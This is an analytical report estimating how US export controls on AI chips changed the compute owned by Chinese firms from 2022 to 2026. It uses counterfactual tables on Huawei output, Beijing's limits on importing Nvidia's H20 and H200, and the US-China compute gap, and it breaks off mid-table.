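Through 2025, memory limited Huawei more than tools and foundries did. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light can print 7-nanometer chips, though with more steps and more defects, and ASML sold 70% of its most advanced DUV machines to Chinese buyers in 2024, according to CNAS (2025). Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could have finished 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000. At 0.76 H100e each, the extra 370,000 would have added about 0.3 million H100e, bringing total Chinese output through 2025 to 1.2 million H100e.

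For 2026, the same analysis projects more than 5 million 910Cs, or at least 3.8 million H100e, if memory supply were unlimited. This figure measures chipmaking capacity and is not a realistic forecast of sales. At 128 gigabytes per chip, 5 million 910Cs need 640 million gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips need about 1.7 billion gigabytes if each has as much memory as a B300. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM, so Huawei would need about a fifth of the world's HBM. Samsung had older HBM that Western chip designers did not want, but supplying that much in 2026 would have taken memory from other buyers.

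Better tools would have helped the Chinese memory maker CXMT increase HBM output sooner. But in B, Huawei could have kept buying HBM from Samsung, so CXMT would have had less reason to hurry.

### Whether the controls speeded up the industry

Some analysts think the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their main competitor. Market analyst Robert Castellano argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (2026) that a captive market gives them customers that subsidies alone could not, and that their shipments could approach 10 million accelerators a year by 2030. The rise in Chinese vendors' market share, from no more than a tenth before the controls to 41% in 2025, supports his claim about customers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that their share will reach about half in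 2026.

More customers can also help Huawei improve its chips and software. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which developers who cannot get Nvidia chips adapt their models to Huawei's Ascend chips, find faults in Huawei's CANN software and help fix them. So far this has had little effect, and developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

The usual reply, that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, explains why China would have had an AI chip industry anyway, but not why customers turned to Chinese chips. A national AI plan from 2017 already identified hardware as a weakness, and both Huawei's Ascend program and SMIC's EUV order date from 2018. But even with state support and a chip twice as fast as the V100, Chinese designers had very little of the market.

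The upstream controls also stimulated investment in Chinese chipmaking. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei would have had little reason to build its own factories on that scale if it could still have ordered from TSMC.

The chip controls probably sped up the Chinese industry by giving it customers, while the upstream controls limited what it could make for them. Through 2026 the lack of memory has mattered more than the protected market, since Huawei cannot fill the orders it already has. If the extra revenue leads to more capacity, most of the benefit will come later.

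### The domestic contribution in each counterfactual

The estimates below assume a total market of 2.3 million H100e by the end of 2025 and 4.8 million by the end of 2026. These totals combine 15% of Nvidia's sales, extended to December 2026 at the latest quarterly rate, with a 5% share for Chinese chips. The low estimate for B doubles that share to 10%, assuming that TSMC's factories would have given Huawei a better chip but not a mass market. The high estimate gives Chinese designers half the market. For 2025, that matches the 1.2 million H100e they could have made with enough memory. They could have made more for 2026, but half is already a larger share of sales than they achieved in 2025, when Nvidia's best chips were banned.

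The high estimate for A can be added to Nvidia's sales, because it consists mostly of orders that Nvidia could not fill. In B, most of the additional Chinese chips would have replaced Nvidia's, so they would have raised China's total holdings by much less than the amount in the table. None of these amounts should be added to the estimates based on capital spending, which already assign the whole chip budget to Nvidia. Amounts are in millions of H100e, counted from the start of production.

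| Case | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0.9 | 1.9 | ChinaTalk; Epoch AI and DIGITIMES for 2026 |
| A, low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% of the market |
| A, high | 0.5 | 0.9 | Orders Nvidia could not fill, plus Alibaba's and Baidu's own chips |
| B, low | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% of the market |
| B, high | 1.2 | 2.4 | Half of the market |

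## Beijing's limits on buying foreign chips

The estimates so far assume that Chinese firms could import any chip they could pay for and Nvidia could supply. Since the summer of 2025, Beijing has limited imports even of chips that Washington allows. It told companies to avoid the H20, barred foreign accelerators from state-funded data centers, and let only small batches of H200s into the mainland. An estimate therefore requires an assumption about whether Beijing would have done the same without the US controls. This assumption greatly affects the result, because Chinese firms would otherwise have bought most of their chips in the same period.

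### Rules for state bodies and early guidance

China began replacing foreign technology in sensitive institutions years before the chip controls. In 2014 its banking regulator told banks to make at least 75% of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019, then suspended the rule a year later after foreign governments and companies objected. In 2019 the Communist Party's Central Office ordered government offices and public institutions to replace foreign computers and software within three years, according to the Financial Times. Purchasing guidelines from December 2023 steered government agencies away from Intel and AMD processors.

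These rules applied to office computers and servers at state bodies and banks. Private companies could still buy foreign accelerators, and Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market when the US export controls began.

In 2024 local governments extended the policy to accelerators. Shanghai aimed for more than half the chips in new AI data centers to be Chinese by 2025, and the city of Beijing offered subsidies to companies that bought Chinese chips. That September, Bloomberg reported that national regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20. They gave informal advice instead of imposing a ban because they did not want to handicap Chinese AI companies. The advice had no visible effect on total sales, which set a record in each of the next two quarters.

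### The H20 and state-funded data centers in 2025

Beijing hardened its policy within weeks of Washington's July 2025 decision to reopen H20 sales. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and asked some of them why they needed it. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX 6000D, another reduced-performance chip Nvidia had made for China. Weak orders for the RTX 6000D in 2025 therefore reflected official pressure as well as buyers' hopes for a better chip.

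H20 sales almost stopped. In August, Colette Kress had said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased. According to VectorShift's summary of the next earnings call, Nvidia sold only about $50 million and attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when Washington stopped the sales.

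The lost H20s would have added little raw throughput. At the earlier pace of $9 billion to $14 billion a year, Chinese firms would have bought 310,000 to 490,000 of them between August and December. They would have added 47,000 to 74,000 H100e, or at most about 4% of what Chinese firms owned at the end of the year. The loss for inference was much larger because the same chips have as much memory bandwidth as 370,000 to 590,000 H100s.

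In November 2025 Reuters reported a stricter rule that new data centers that received state money could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects one by one. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centers since 2021, so the rule affected a large part of the market. It did not directly cover data centers that internet companies paid for themselves.

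### The H200 in 2026

Washington began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, but Beijing kept the chips out. Reuters reported that month that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not permitted. Every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By mid-May Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies, which Brookings' *Ball game's over* attributes to Beijing's objections.

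The first few chips had arrived by mid-July, when Jeffrey Kessler of BIS called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Meanwhile, US licences had come to cover a broader group of buyers (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

Beijing eased its position that same month because demand for computing power had soared. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. Companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the change as a way to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers caught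 up. Officials still wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

The first approved batches of H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Washington had licensed the chips, but Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of them outside the mainland. The regulators allowed shipments to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, Deccan Chronicle reports. Hong Kong lacks the power to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

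Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). Running them all would take about 840 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Kessler's July statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all of these chips must have arrived within about four months.

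| Date in 2026 | US permission | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Licences for about 10 companies | No H200s sold |
| Mid-July | Licences for more companies | A "very small quantity" |
| August | Up to about 100,000 chips per company | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| Early November | Licences still in force | About 40,000 in the mainland and 600,000 in Hong Kong |

Most of the chips in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia or its partners. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October 25 (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At about $27,000 each (Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates*, 2026), that is about 89,000 chips. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to Chinese customers were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion Data Center revenue (凤凰网's *H200流入中国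 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*, "H200s flow into China, but Nvidia puts them at under 1% of revenue", 2026), which is fewer than 33,000 more chips at the same price.

Nvidia had therefore sold at most about 122,000 H200s to Chinese customers by late October. The other 480,000 or more of the 600,000 are close to the 500,000 that Tom's Hardware says Nvidia was holding in August, mostly for Chinese buyers. An estimate of realized holdings should leave out these unsold chips until a Chinese company buys them. Counting all 600,000 would add 600,000 H100e, equal to 17% of the 3.5 million that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese companies will own at the end of 2026.

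On November 17 Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips is one possible reason, but Beijing may not be solely responsible for the lack of deliveries after that date.

### What the episode measures

The H200 episode is the closest thing to an experiment on the chip controls, because Washington loosened a limit while Chinese demand stayed strong. Legal imports cannot exceed the number of chips that firms want (D), the number that Washington permits (W) or the number that Beijing permits (L). If Nvidia has enough chips in stock, imports are

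Q = min(D, W, L),

which means the smallest of the three. More US permission raises imports only if W is the smallest.

In 2026, W rose from zero to about 880,000 chips by May, including some from AMD. By July, Chinese companies had asked their government to approve purchases of more than 400,000 H200s, which is a conservative estimate of D. Only about 40,000 had reached the mainland under the new licences by November, about a tenth of what companies had requested, though Nvidia had several hundred thousand available. L was therefore the smallest of the three quantities.

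High prices in mainland China rule out a lack of interest as the explanation. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to the Reuters report on the Hong Kong stockpile. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, compared with about $37,000 for a licensed chip in a similar server. Rising memory prices and tighter enforcement against smuggling explain part of the increase, but buyers would hardly pay so much if they could import the chips from Hong Kong.

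Beijing's limits therefore explain why few Nvidia chips entered China legally from August 2025 on. They do not explain the months between Washington's approval of the H200 in December and its first licences. US controls still explain why Chinese firms could not buy the B200 or B300, which Washington never approved for sale to China. Even for the H200, the experiment tested only a partial easing of US controls, because Washington charged a fee, required tests in the United States and could withdraw the licences.

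The episode is weak evidence about 2022 to 2024, because Washington's limit was the smallest then. Beijing may have been willing to let in many more chips than Chinese firms could legally buy, so imports from those years establish only a minimum for L, such as the nearly one million H20s that Beijing let in during 2024. Projecting the 2026 restrictions back to 2023 would be inconsistent with the evidence from those years, when Chinese companies bought nearly every Nvidia chip made for them.

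The experiment also began three years after the first controls. By 2026, Chinese officials had watched Washington allow the H20, ban it and allow it again. Their response to the H200 shows how Beijing reacts when the United States loosens controls after years of restrictions and reversals. Beijing would have had different reasons to act in counterfactual A, which has no such history.

### Would Beijing have acted without the controls?

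The older rules for state bodies are the best evidence that Beijing would have limited purchases of foreign chips even without US export controls. The government set out to replace foreign office computers and software even though American companies could still sell them in China, and it could have done the same with accelerators once Chinese alternatives were good enough. However, the 2019 order followed US actions against the Chinese telecom companies ZTE and Huawei, which had already shown that Washington could cut Chinese companies off from American suppliers.

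Beijing would also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers without the controls. Officials worried that an influx of American processors would hold back the domestic industry, according to The Straits Times. In counterfactual A, Nvidia would have been an even stronger competitor because it could have sold its best chips in China at normal prices. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* says that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers even after Washington relaxed its rules.

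But without the controls, Beijing would also have had a much smaller domestic chip industry to protect. Chinese designers might have held only 5% of the market, too little to replace Nvidia quickly. The Financial Times reported that before regulators told companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D, officials had concluded that Chinese chips matched or beat the Nvidia products still allowed under US rules. They could not have reached the same conclusion about the B200. A ban on American chips would have deprived Chinese AI companies of far more compute, and officials had already held off banning the H20 in 2024 to avoid that kind of damage.

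The timing supports the view that Beijing was reacting to US policy. For years its procurement rules did not restrict which accelerators private companies could buy, and the strict measures came only after Washington had banned the H20 and then released it. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials found the remark insulting, according to the Financial Times, and it contributed to the guidance against the H20. Washington would have had no reason to sell China weakened chips if it had never restricted the better ones.

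The timing of Beijing's limits does not by itself show that US controls caused them, because Chinese chips were also improving. Beijing may have tightened its rules in 2025 mainly because Huawei could finally supply hundreds of thousands of accelerators. But Huawei owed many of its accelerator sales to the US controls, which had removed its strongest competitor, so the controls would still be partly responsible for Beijing's decision.

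Official complaints about security also suggest that Beijing's limits were partly a response to the US controls. When the internet regulator summoned Nvidia, it cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, which the lawmakers wanted in order to detect smuggling that the controls had created. Chinese suspicion of foreign technology is older than these proposals, and officials would have worried about a rival power's chips anyway. But the complaint about the H20 would have made little sense without the controls.

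Fear of another cutoff is probably the strongest link between US export controls and Beijing's limits on foreign chips. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute attributes Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 to its experience with repeated US controls. After the rule on remote access in November 2026, the economist Tan Kong Yam told Kok and colleagues that China could not depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* concludes that the controls from October 2022 on "turbocharged" a self-reliance drive that already existed. In a later analysis, the firm expects Beijing to stay on this course even if US policy remains undecided. That persistence would not show that the policy arose independently of the controls, since a government can keep building domestic supply long after the threat that prompted it has passed.

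Even without US export controls, Beijing would probably have pushed government offices and some state-funded data centers toward Chinese accelerators, as it had with computers and software. It probably would not have stopped private companies from buying Nvidia's best chips in 2025 and 2026, when they urgently needed compute and Chinese factories could not supply enough. The limits on private companies are therefore probably mostly an effect of the controls.

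### Two treatments in the estimate

If Beijing limits purchases of foreign chips because of the US controls, those limits disappear in counterfactual A, and the estimates from the sales trend and from budgets need no correction. If Beijing would have imposed the limits anyway, they remain in the counterfactual and lower both counterfactual holdings and the effect of the controls by the same amount.

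Let X be the Nvidia compute that Chinese firms would have bought from August 2025 on without either government's limits, and let f be the share of it that an independent Beijing policy would have blocked. The policy would have lowered Chinese purchases by f × X.

If Chinese firms had bought a flat 15% share of Nvidia's sales, X would be about 2.7 million H100e, or two-thirds of all the Nvidia compute they would have bought since the start of 2022. Nvidia's total revenue was $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and $68.1 billion in the next. Data centers supplied about 90% of it, so these two quarters brought in about 58% of the fiscal year's Data Center revenue. If compute sales followed the same pattern, Chinese firms would have bought about 0.8 million H100e in those six months and another 1.9 million in the nine months to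 October 2026.

State-backed buyers' share of AI spending is a rough guide to f. In 2025 the large technology companies' capital spending was about 60% of Bank of America's estimate of AI capital spending in all of China. The other 40% presumably includes other private companies as well as telecom carriers and state projects, so 40% is a high estimate of the share of purchases that an independent policy aimed at state-backed buyers would have blocked. The table shows cumulative Nvidia purchases in millions of H100e, and its last row shows the extreme case of a complete block on Nvidia chips.

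| Treatment of Beijing's policy | Share blocked from August 2025 | To January 2026 | To October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the controls | 0% | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Independent, aimed at state-backed buyers | 40% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Independent, aimed at all buyers | 100% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Assuming that Beijing limits only state-backed buyers changes the estimate to January 2026 by 0.3 million H100e and the estimate to October by 1.1 million. A complete block is hard to defend as an independent policy, since Beijing let in some H200s even while it was trying hardest to reduce its dependence on American chips. The 0% and 40% rows are more reasonable.

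Total Chinese holdings would fall by less than these figures, because buyers who could not get Nvidia chips would have bought some Chinese ones. Chinese designers actually supplied roughly 1 million H100e between August 2025 and October 2026. If Chinese chipmakers had expanded as fast without the controls as they did under them, that supply would have been nearly enough to replace the 1.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips blocked in the 40% case. They probably would have expanded more slowly, because private companies would still have been buying from Nvidia.

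## Combining the estimates and dividing the shortfall among its causes

Chinese firms could buy only as much compute as they wanted, could afford and could get from the chipmakers. Counterfactual holdings are therefore estimated by taking the lowest of these three limits in each year, summing over the years, and adding the Chinese-made chips that would still have sold. For counterfactual A, which removes only the chip controls, the middle estimate is 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, compared with the 1.9 million that Chinese firms actually owned. At the end of 2026 it is 5.2 million, compared with 3.5 million. These totals are this report's own calculations and have wide margins of error.

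### The lowest limit in each year

Let D be the Nvidia compute that Chinese firms would have wanted in a given year, B the amount their budgets would have covered, and S the amount Nvidia would have supplied. They would then have bought

N = min(D, B, S),

and their holdings would have been

C = ΣN + H,

where H stands for Chinese-made chips. AMD's sales were too small to matter. The middle case uses these figures, in millions of H100e.

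| Year | Demand (D) | Budget (B) | Supply (S) | Lowest (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | – | – | – | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2026 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The first row needs no separate limits, because until October 2023 Chinese firms could still buy chips that were about as fast as Nvidia's best. The 0.3 million figure is slightly more than they actually bought, to allow for the sales Nvidia lost late that year.

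Demand for 2024 and 2025 is the compute Chinese buyers would have got by spending the same money on unrestricted Nvidia chips as they spent on H20s, smuggled chips and Huawei's chips. The 2025 figure also includes H20 sales that Washington's ban prevented. For 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) cites reported orders for more than 2 million H200s, though some of those orders may be inflated. The same money, about $51 billion, would have bought 2.8 million H100e of Nvidia's newest chips.

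Each year's accelerator budget is an assumed 45% of companies' capital spending. For 2025, that spending is $75 billion, the central estimate of what the large companies would have spent with free access to chips. For 2026, it is the $118 billion they are expected to spend even under the controls. The 2024 budget is the weakest input. It is based on American spending of roughly $250 billion divided by the US-to-China ratio for that year, plus an allowance for ByteDance and an assumed increase for better chip access, the same as in 2025.

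The supply estimate is 15% of Nvidia's sales, the share that best fits the sales trend. Even under the controls, Chinese buyers took H20s and smuggled chips worth about $16 billion at normal prices in 2024, or 16% of Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware.

Counting rented compute is another way to check the 15%. At the end of 2025, Chinese firms owned 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e of Nvidia chips and rented another 0.7 to 1.0 million H100e abroad, presumably mostly on Nvidia chips. The total is 11% to 15% of all the compute Nvidia had sold since early 2022. Without the controls, Chinese firms would very likely have used at least as large a share.

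Supply is the lowest of the three limits in every year, so Nvidia would have run short of chips for China before Chinese firms ran short of money. The other two limits are at most about 50% higher. Even if Nvidia had filled every order, purchases through 2026 would have risen from 4.6 million to only about 5.9 million H100e.

The middle case adds 0.1 million H100e of Chinese-made chips by the end of 2024, 0.3 million by the end of 2025 and 0.6 million by the end of 2026. The last two figures are midpoints of the range for counterfactual A. Companies could have paid for these chips. In 2025 they would have had about $10 billion left after buying Nvidia's chips, enough for 0.2 million H100e at the price of Huawei's 910B.

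### Channels that would have disappeared

The controls created or greatly enlarged several of the channels through which Chinese firms got compute. The figures below, in millions of H100e, compare actual holdings at the end of 2025 with the middle case.

| Source of chips | Realized | Counterfactual A |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.9 | 0.3 |
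| Total | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Without the controls, China's legal imports would have been 1.7 million H100e higher, but its total holdings would have been only 0.6 million higher, because smuggled and Chinese-made chips replaced about two-thirds of the lost legal imports. An estimate of the loss that counted only legal sales would be nearly three times as large.

Developers get less out of Chinese-made chips than the rated speeds suggest, so the 0.6 million probably understates the loss for training.

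### Low, middle and high cases

China's share of Nvidia's sales is 10% in the low case and 20% in the high case, the same range Epoch AI uses for the share of A100s that Chinese customers bought before the controls. Chinese designers sell 0.2 million H100e by the end of 2026 in the low case and 0.9 million in the high case. In the low case, supply remains the lowest limit. In the high case, Nvidia would have supplied about 3.2 million H100e in 2026, more than the demand and budget limits in the middle case, so the high case raises both. It assumes orders worth as much as about 2.3 million H200s and that ByteDance spends the full $70 billion it discussed, which would raise the budget limit to about 3.6 million H100e.

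| End of | Realized holdings | A, low | A, middle | A, high | Control effect in A | B, rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 (0 to 0.4) | about the same as A |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.6 (0 to 1.5) | 1.9–4.1 |
| 2026 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 1.7 (0 to 3.5) | 3.5–8.5 |

With the low inputs, the formula gives 1.6 million H100e for the end of 2025, which is less than Chinese firms actually owned. Lifting the controls could have reduced their holdings only if Nvidia had driven Chinese chips off the market and then failed to deliver enough of its own. Buyers would have gone back to Huawei before that happened, so the low case uses realized holdings, and the estimated effect of the controls is zero. Even zero is pessimistic, because it assumes that without controls China would have received a smaller share of Nvidia's sales than it did in 2024,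 when the best chip Nvidia could legally sell there was the H20.

The effect of the controls was small at the end of 2024 because most of Nvidia's sales came later. Nvidia sold about 5.5 million H100e from early 2022 to January 2025 and about 25 million in the next 23 months, so the same share of sales represents far more compute in the later period.

Counterfactual B also removes the limits on chipmaking tools, memory and foreign foundries. Its low case is the same as A's, but its high case is 0.7 million H100e higher in 2025 and 1.5 million higher in 2026. The low case applies if every additional Huawei chip replaces an Nvidia sale, and the high case if every one adds to the total. The two counterfactuals barely differ for 2024, because Huawei was still getting TSMC-made processors through a Chinese intermediary and the United States did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until December.

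### Counting rented compute

In counterfactual A, Chinese firms would have owned some of the compute they now rent abroad, so that part has to come out of the rented total. Let L be rented compute and q the share of it that replaces barred chips. The control effect on all the compute that Chinese firms can use is then

(C − R) − q × L.

Nobody has measured q, but it lies between zero and 100%. Some renting would have happened anyway, because even companies that can buy any chip also rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta rents from Google and the cloud company CoreWeave, although it buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers. Chinese companies would also have wanted some capacity near their foreign users. But q is more than zero, since the clusters in Southeast Asia contain the chips that Washington bars from China. The middle column below assumes 50%. Amounts are in millions of H100e.

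| End of | Rented compute left out | Half of it replaces barred chips | All of it replaces barred chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2026 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The negative figure would mean that the controls increased the compute available to Chinese firms, which is implausible. It arises because the supply limit leaves out chips that foreign cloud companies bought for Chinese tenants. Nvidia could have sold many of those chips directly to the tenants, which would have raised China's share of its sales above 15%. The controls probably reduced usable compute at the end of 2025 by between zero and 0.6 million H100e.

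There is no estimate of rented compute for the end of 2024. The calculation will change again for 2027, because the November 2026 rule on remote access could remove much of L without making any replacement available for Chinese firms to buy.

### Which input moves the result most

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help most. The middle estimate of the effect of the controls at the end of 2026 is 1.7 million H100e.

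| Input | Values tried | Control effect, in millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of Nvidia's sales in 2025 and 2026 | 10% to 20% | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Purchases Beijing would have blocked anyway from August 2025 | 40% to none | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Nvidia's average price per H100e | 15% higher to 15% lower | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Realized holdings | 3.8 million to 3.1 million | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Chinese-made chips in A | 0.2 million to 0.9 million | 1.3 to 2.0 |
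| Extra capacity built for China from 2025 | none to full | 1.7 to 2.3 |

China's share of Nvidia's sales affects the estimate most. Each percentage point in 2025 and 2026 adds 250,000 H100e, until purchases in 2026 reach the middle case's demand of 2.8 million. Nobody could observe this share after the spring of 2025, when legal sales nearly stopped, so more research on the years before the controls would not narrow the range much.

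The row for Beijing's policy leaves out the Chinese chips that buyers would have bought instead if Beijing had blocked Nvidia's. Including them would put the control effect above 0.4 million.

Errors in realized holdings affect the estimated shortfall in the opposite direction from errors in the other inputs. If smugglers brought in more chips than the Institute for Progress assumes, as Nanos and colleagues argue, Chinese firms hold more compute than estimated and the controls reduced their holdings by less.

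### Published scenarios for later chip sales

Several published models project what would happen if the US government allowed more sales from now on. They start from holdings in late 2025 or 2026 instead of estimating how the years since 2022 would have gone without controls, but they need the same inputs.

IFP built nine scenarios for sales of the B30A, the half-size Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China. Each assumes that in 2026 American chipmakers produce 6.89 million B300e, 4.34 million of them by Nvidia, and Chinese companies produce 167,000. The 15% row below applies IFP's method to the share used here. The ratios compare one year's new compute, not total holdings.

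| Scenario for 2026 | US-to-China ratio, supply expands | US-to-China ratio, supply fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, with 4% of American output smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 15% of Nvidia's planned output | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| All American chipmakers sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the last case, China gets 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States. At 15%, the American lead is about sixfold, close to the ratio of American holdings at the end of 2025 to what China would have held then without export controls.

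IFP assumes China would buy more chips than the evidence supports. Its 26% figure is China's share of Nvidia's total revenue before the controls, including gaming chips. China's share of data center revenue was about 19%. At the reported price of $22,500 per B30A, 26% of Nvidia's output would cost about $51 billion, nearly everything the large Chinese companies can be expected to spend on accelerators in 2026. IFP's next scenario, in which China buys 45%, would cost $88 billion. IFP defends the 45% level by pointing to 2024, when several makers of chipmaking tools earned well over 40% of their revenue in China during a subsidized rush to stockpile. A similar rush for AI chips would require more state money than Beijing has committed so far.

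For unrestricted H200 sales, IFP finds that the American lead in new compute falls to between 4.0 and 1.3 times at 8-bit speed, or between 6.7 and 2.1 times if American companies fully use the 4-bit speed of their newer chips. The lead shrinks less than with the B30A because H200s provide only 70% as much compute per dollar. IFP also assumes a smaller Chinese subsidy of up to $15 billion in each scenario.

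*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that the January 2026 rule limits exports to about 890,000 H200s. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the limit at up to 2 million. According to the brief, 890,000 chips would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. That implies a projected level below 360,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the 1.9 million H100e that Chinese firms already owned at the end of 2025. The projection must therefore leave out most of the existing stock. The 890,000 H200s would add 47% to that stock.

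Grunewald forecast that Chinese firms would acquire about 320,000 B300e in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this compute to come from H200s and about a quarter from Huawei, with the rest coming from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries. The forecast equals about 1.2 million H100e using the official performance score, as IFP does, because a B300 scores 3.8 times as high as an H100. Using 8-bit speed, where the ratio is 2.4, it equals about 0.8 million.

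The score-based factor of 3.8 is the right one for IFP's Huawei figures. IFP counts 275,000 of Huawei's 910Cs as 55,000 B300e, or 0.2 B300e per chip, and only a factor of 3.8 converts this to the 0.76 H100e per chip that Epoch AI uses. With that factor, IFP's range for Huawei's 2026 output is 240,000 to 610,000 H100e, which is closer to Epoch AI's 880,000 than the range from the 8-bit factor.

Grunewald's forecast of the total has proved more accurate than his breakdown by source. The Institute for Progress's October estimate implies that Chinese firms added about 1.6 million H100e of owned compute in 2026, which is within his range under the score-based conversion. But only about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland by November, whereas his forecast implied several hundred thousand for the year. Huawei chips and smuggled chips made up the difference. In counterfactual A, Chinese firms would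 have added 2.7 million H100e in 2026, about twice his central forecast.

Rhodium Group, whose projections extend furthest ahead, estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies, it projects that the ratio will peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if Chinese chipmakers expand successfully. With strict enforcement, the ratio depends mostly on Chinese production toward the end of the period, and in 2030 it is 17 if production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast.

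### The shortfall against American holdings

The five largest American cloud companies owned about 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had around 5 million, more than twice as much as all Chinese firms together. Epoch AI puts the five companies' share of the world's compute at 63% in early 2024 and 71% in late 2025. Applying these shares to the growth of the world's stock gives the five companies roughly 5.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 40 million at the end of 2026.

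| End of | Five US companies | Shortfall | Control effect, middle case | Share of the shortfall, middle (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 2% (9%) |
| 2025 | 15.6 | 13.7 | 0.6 | 4% (11%) |
| 2026 | 40 | 36.5 | 1.7 | 5% (10%) |

Removing the chip controls alone would have closed very little of the absolute gap between American and Chinese compute. The controls explain more of the gap when it is measured as a ratio, but they are still the smaller cause. American holdings at the end of 2025 were 8.2 times Chinese holdings, with the controls contributing a factor of 1.3 and everything else a factor of 6.2. The second factor is close to the ratio of capital spending that year, when American technology companies outspent Chinese ones by 7.5 to 1. If everyone could have bought the same chips, holdings would have roughly followed spending.

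The controls explain more of the gap between China's holdings and what it would have owned at its earlier share of world AI compute. That share was about a fifth before the controls. A fifth of the 2025 stock would have been 4.4 million H100e, 2.5 million more than Chinese firms owned. The controls account for about a quarter of that shortfall if their effect was 0.6 million H100e, and 60% at the high estimate of 1.5 million. The rest reflects an American building boom that Chinese companies would not have matched even without the controls.

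### Why the order of removal matters

Beijing's limits on foreign chips make the shortfall harder to divide among its causes, because if either the US controls or Beijing's limits were removed, the other would still restrict the same purchases. In an invented example, Chinese holdings are 100 with both in place, 130 without the US controls, 110 without Beijing's limits, and 300 without either.

| Removed first | Effect of the controls | Effect of Beijing's limits |
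|---|---|---|
| US controls | 30 | 170 |
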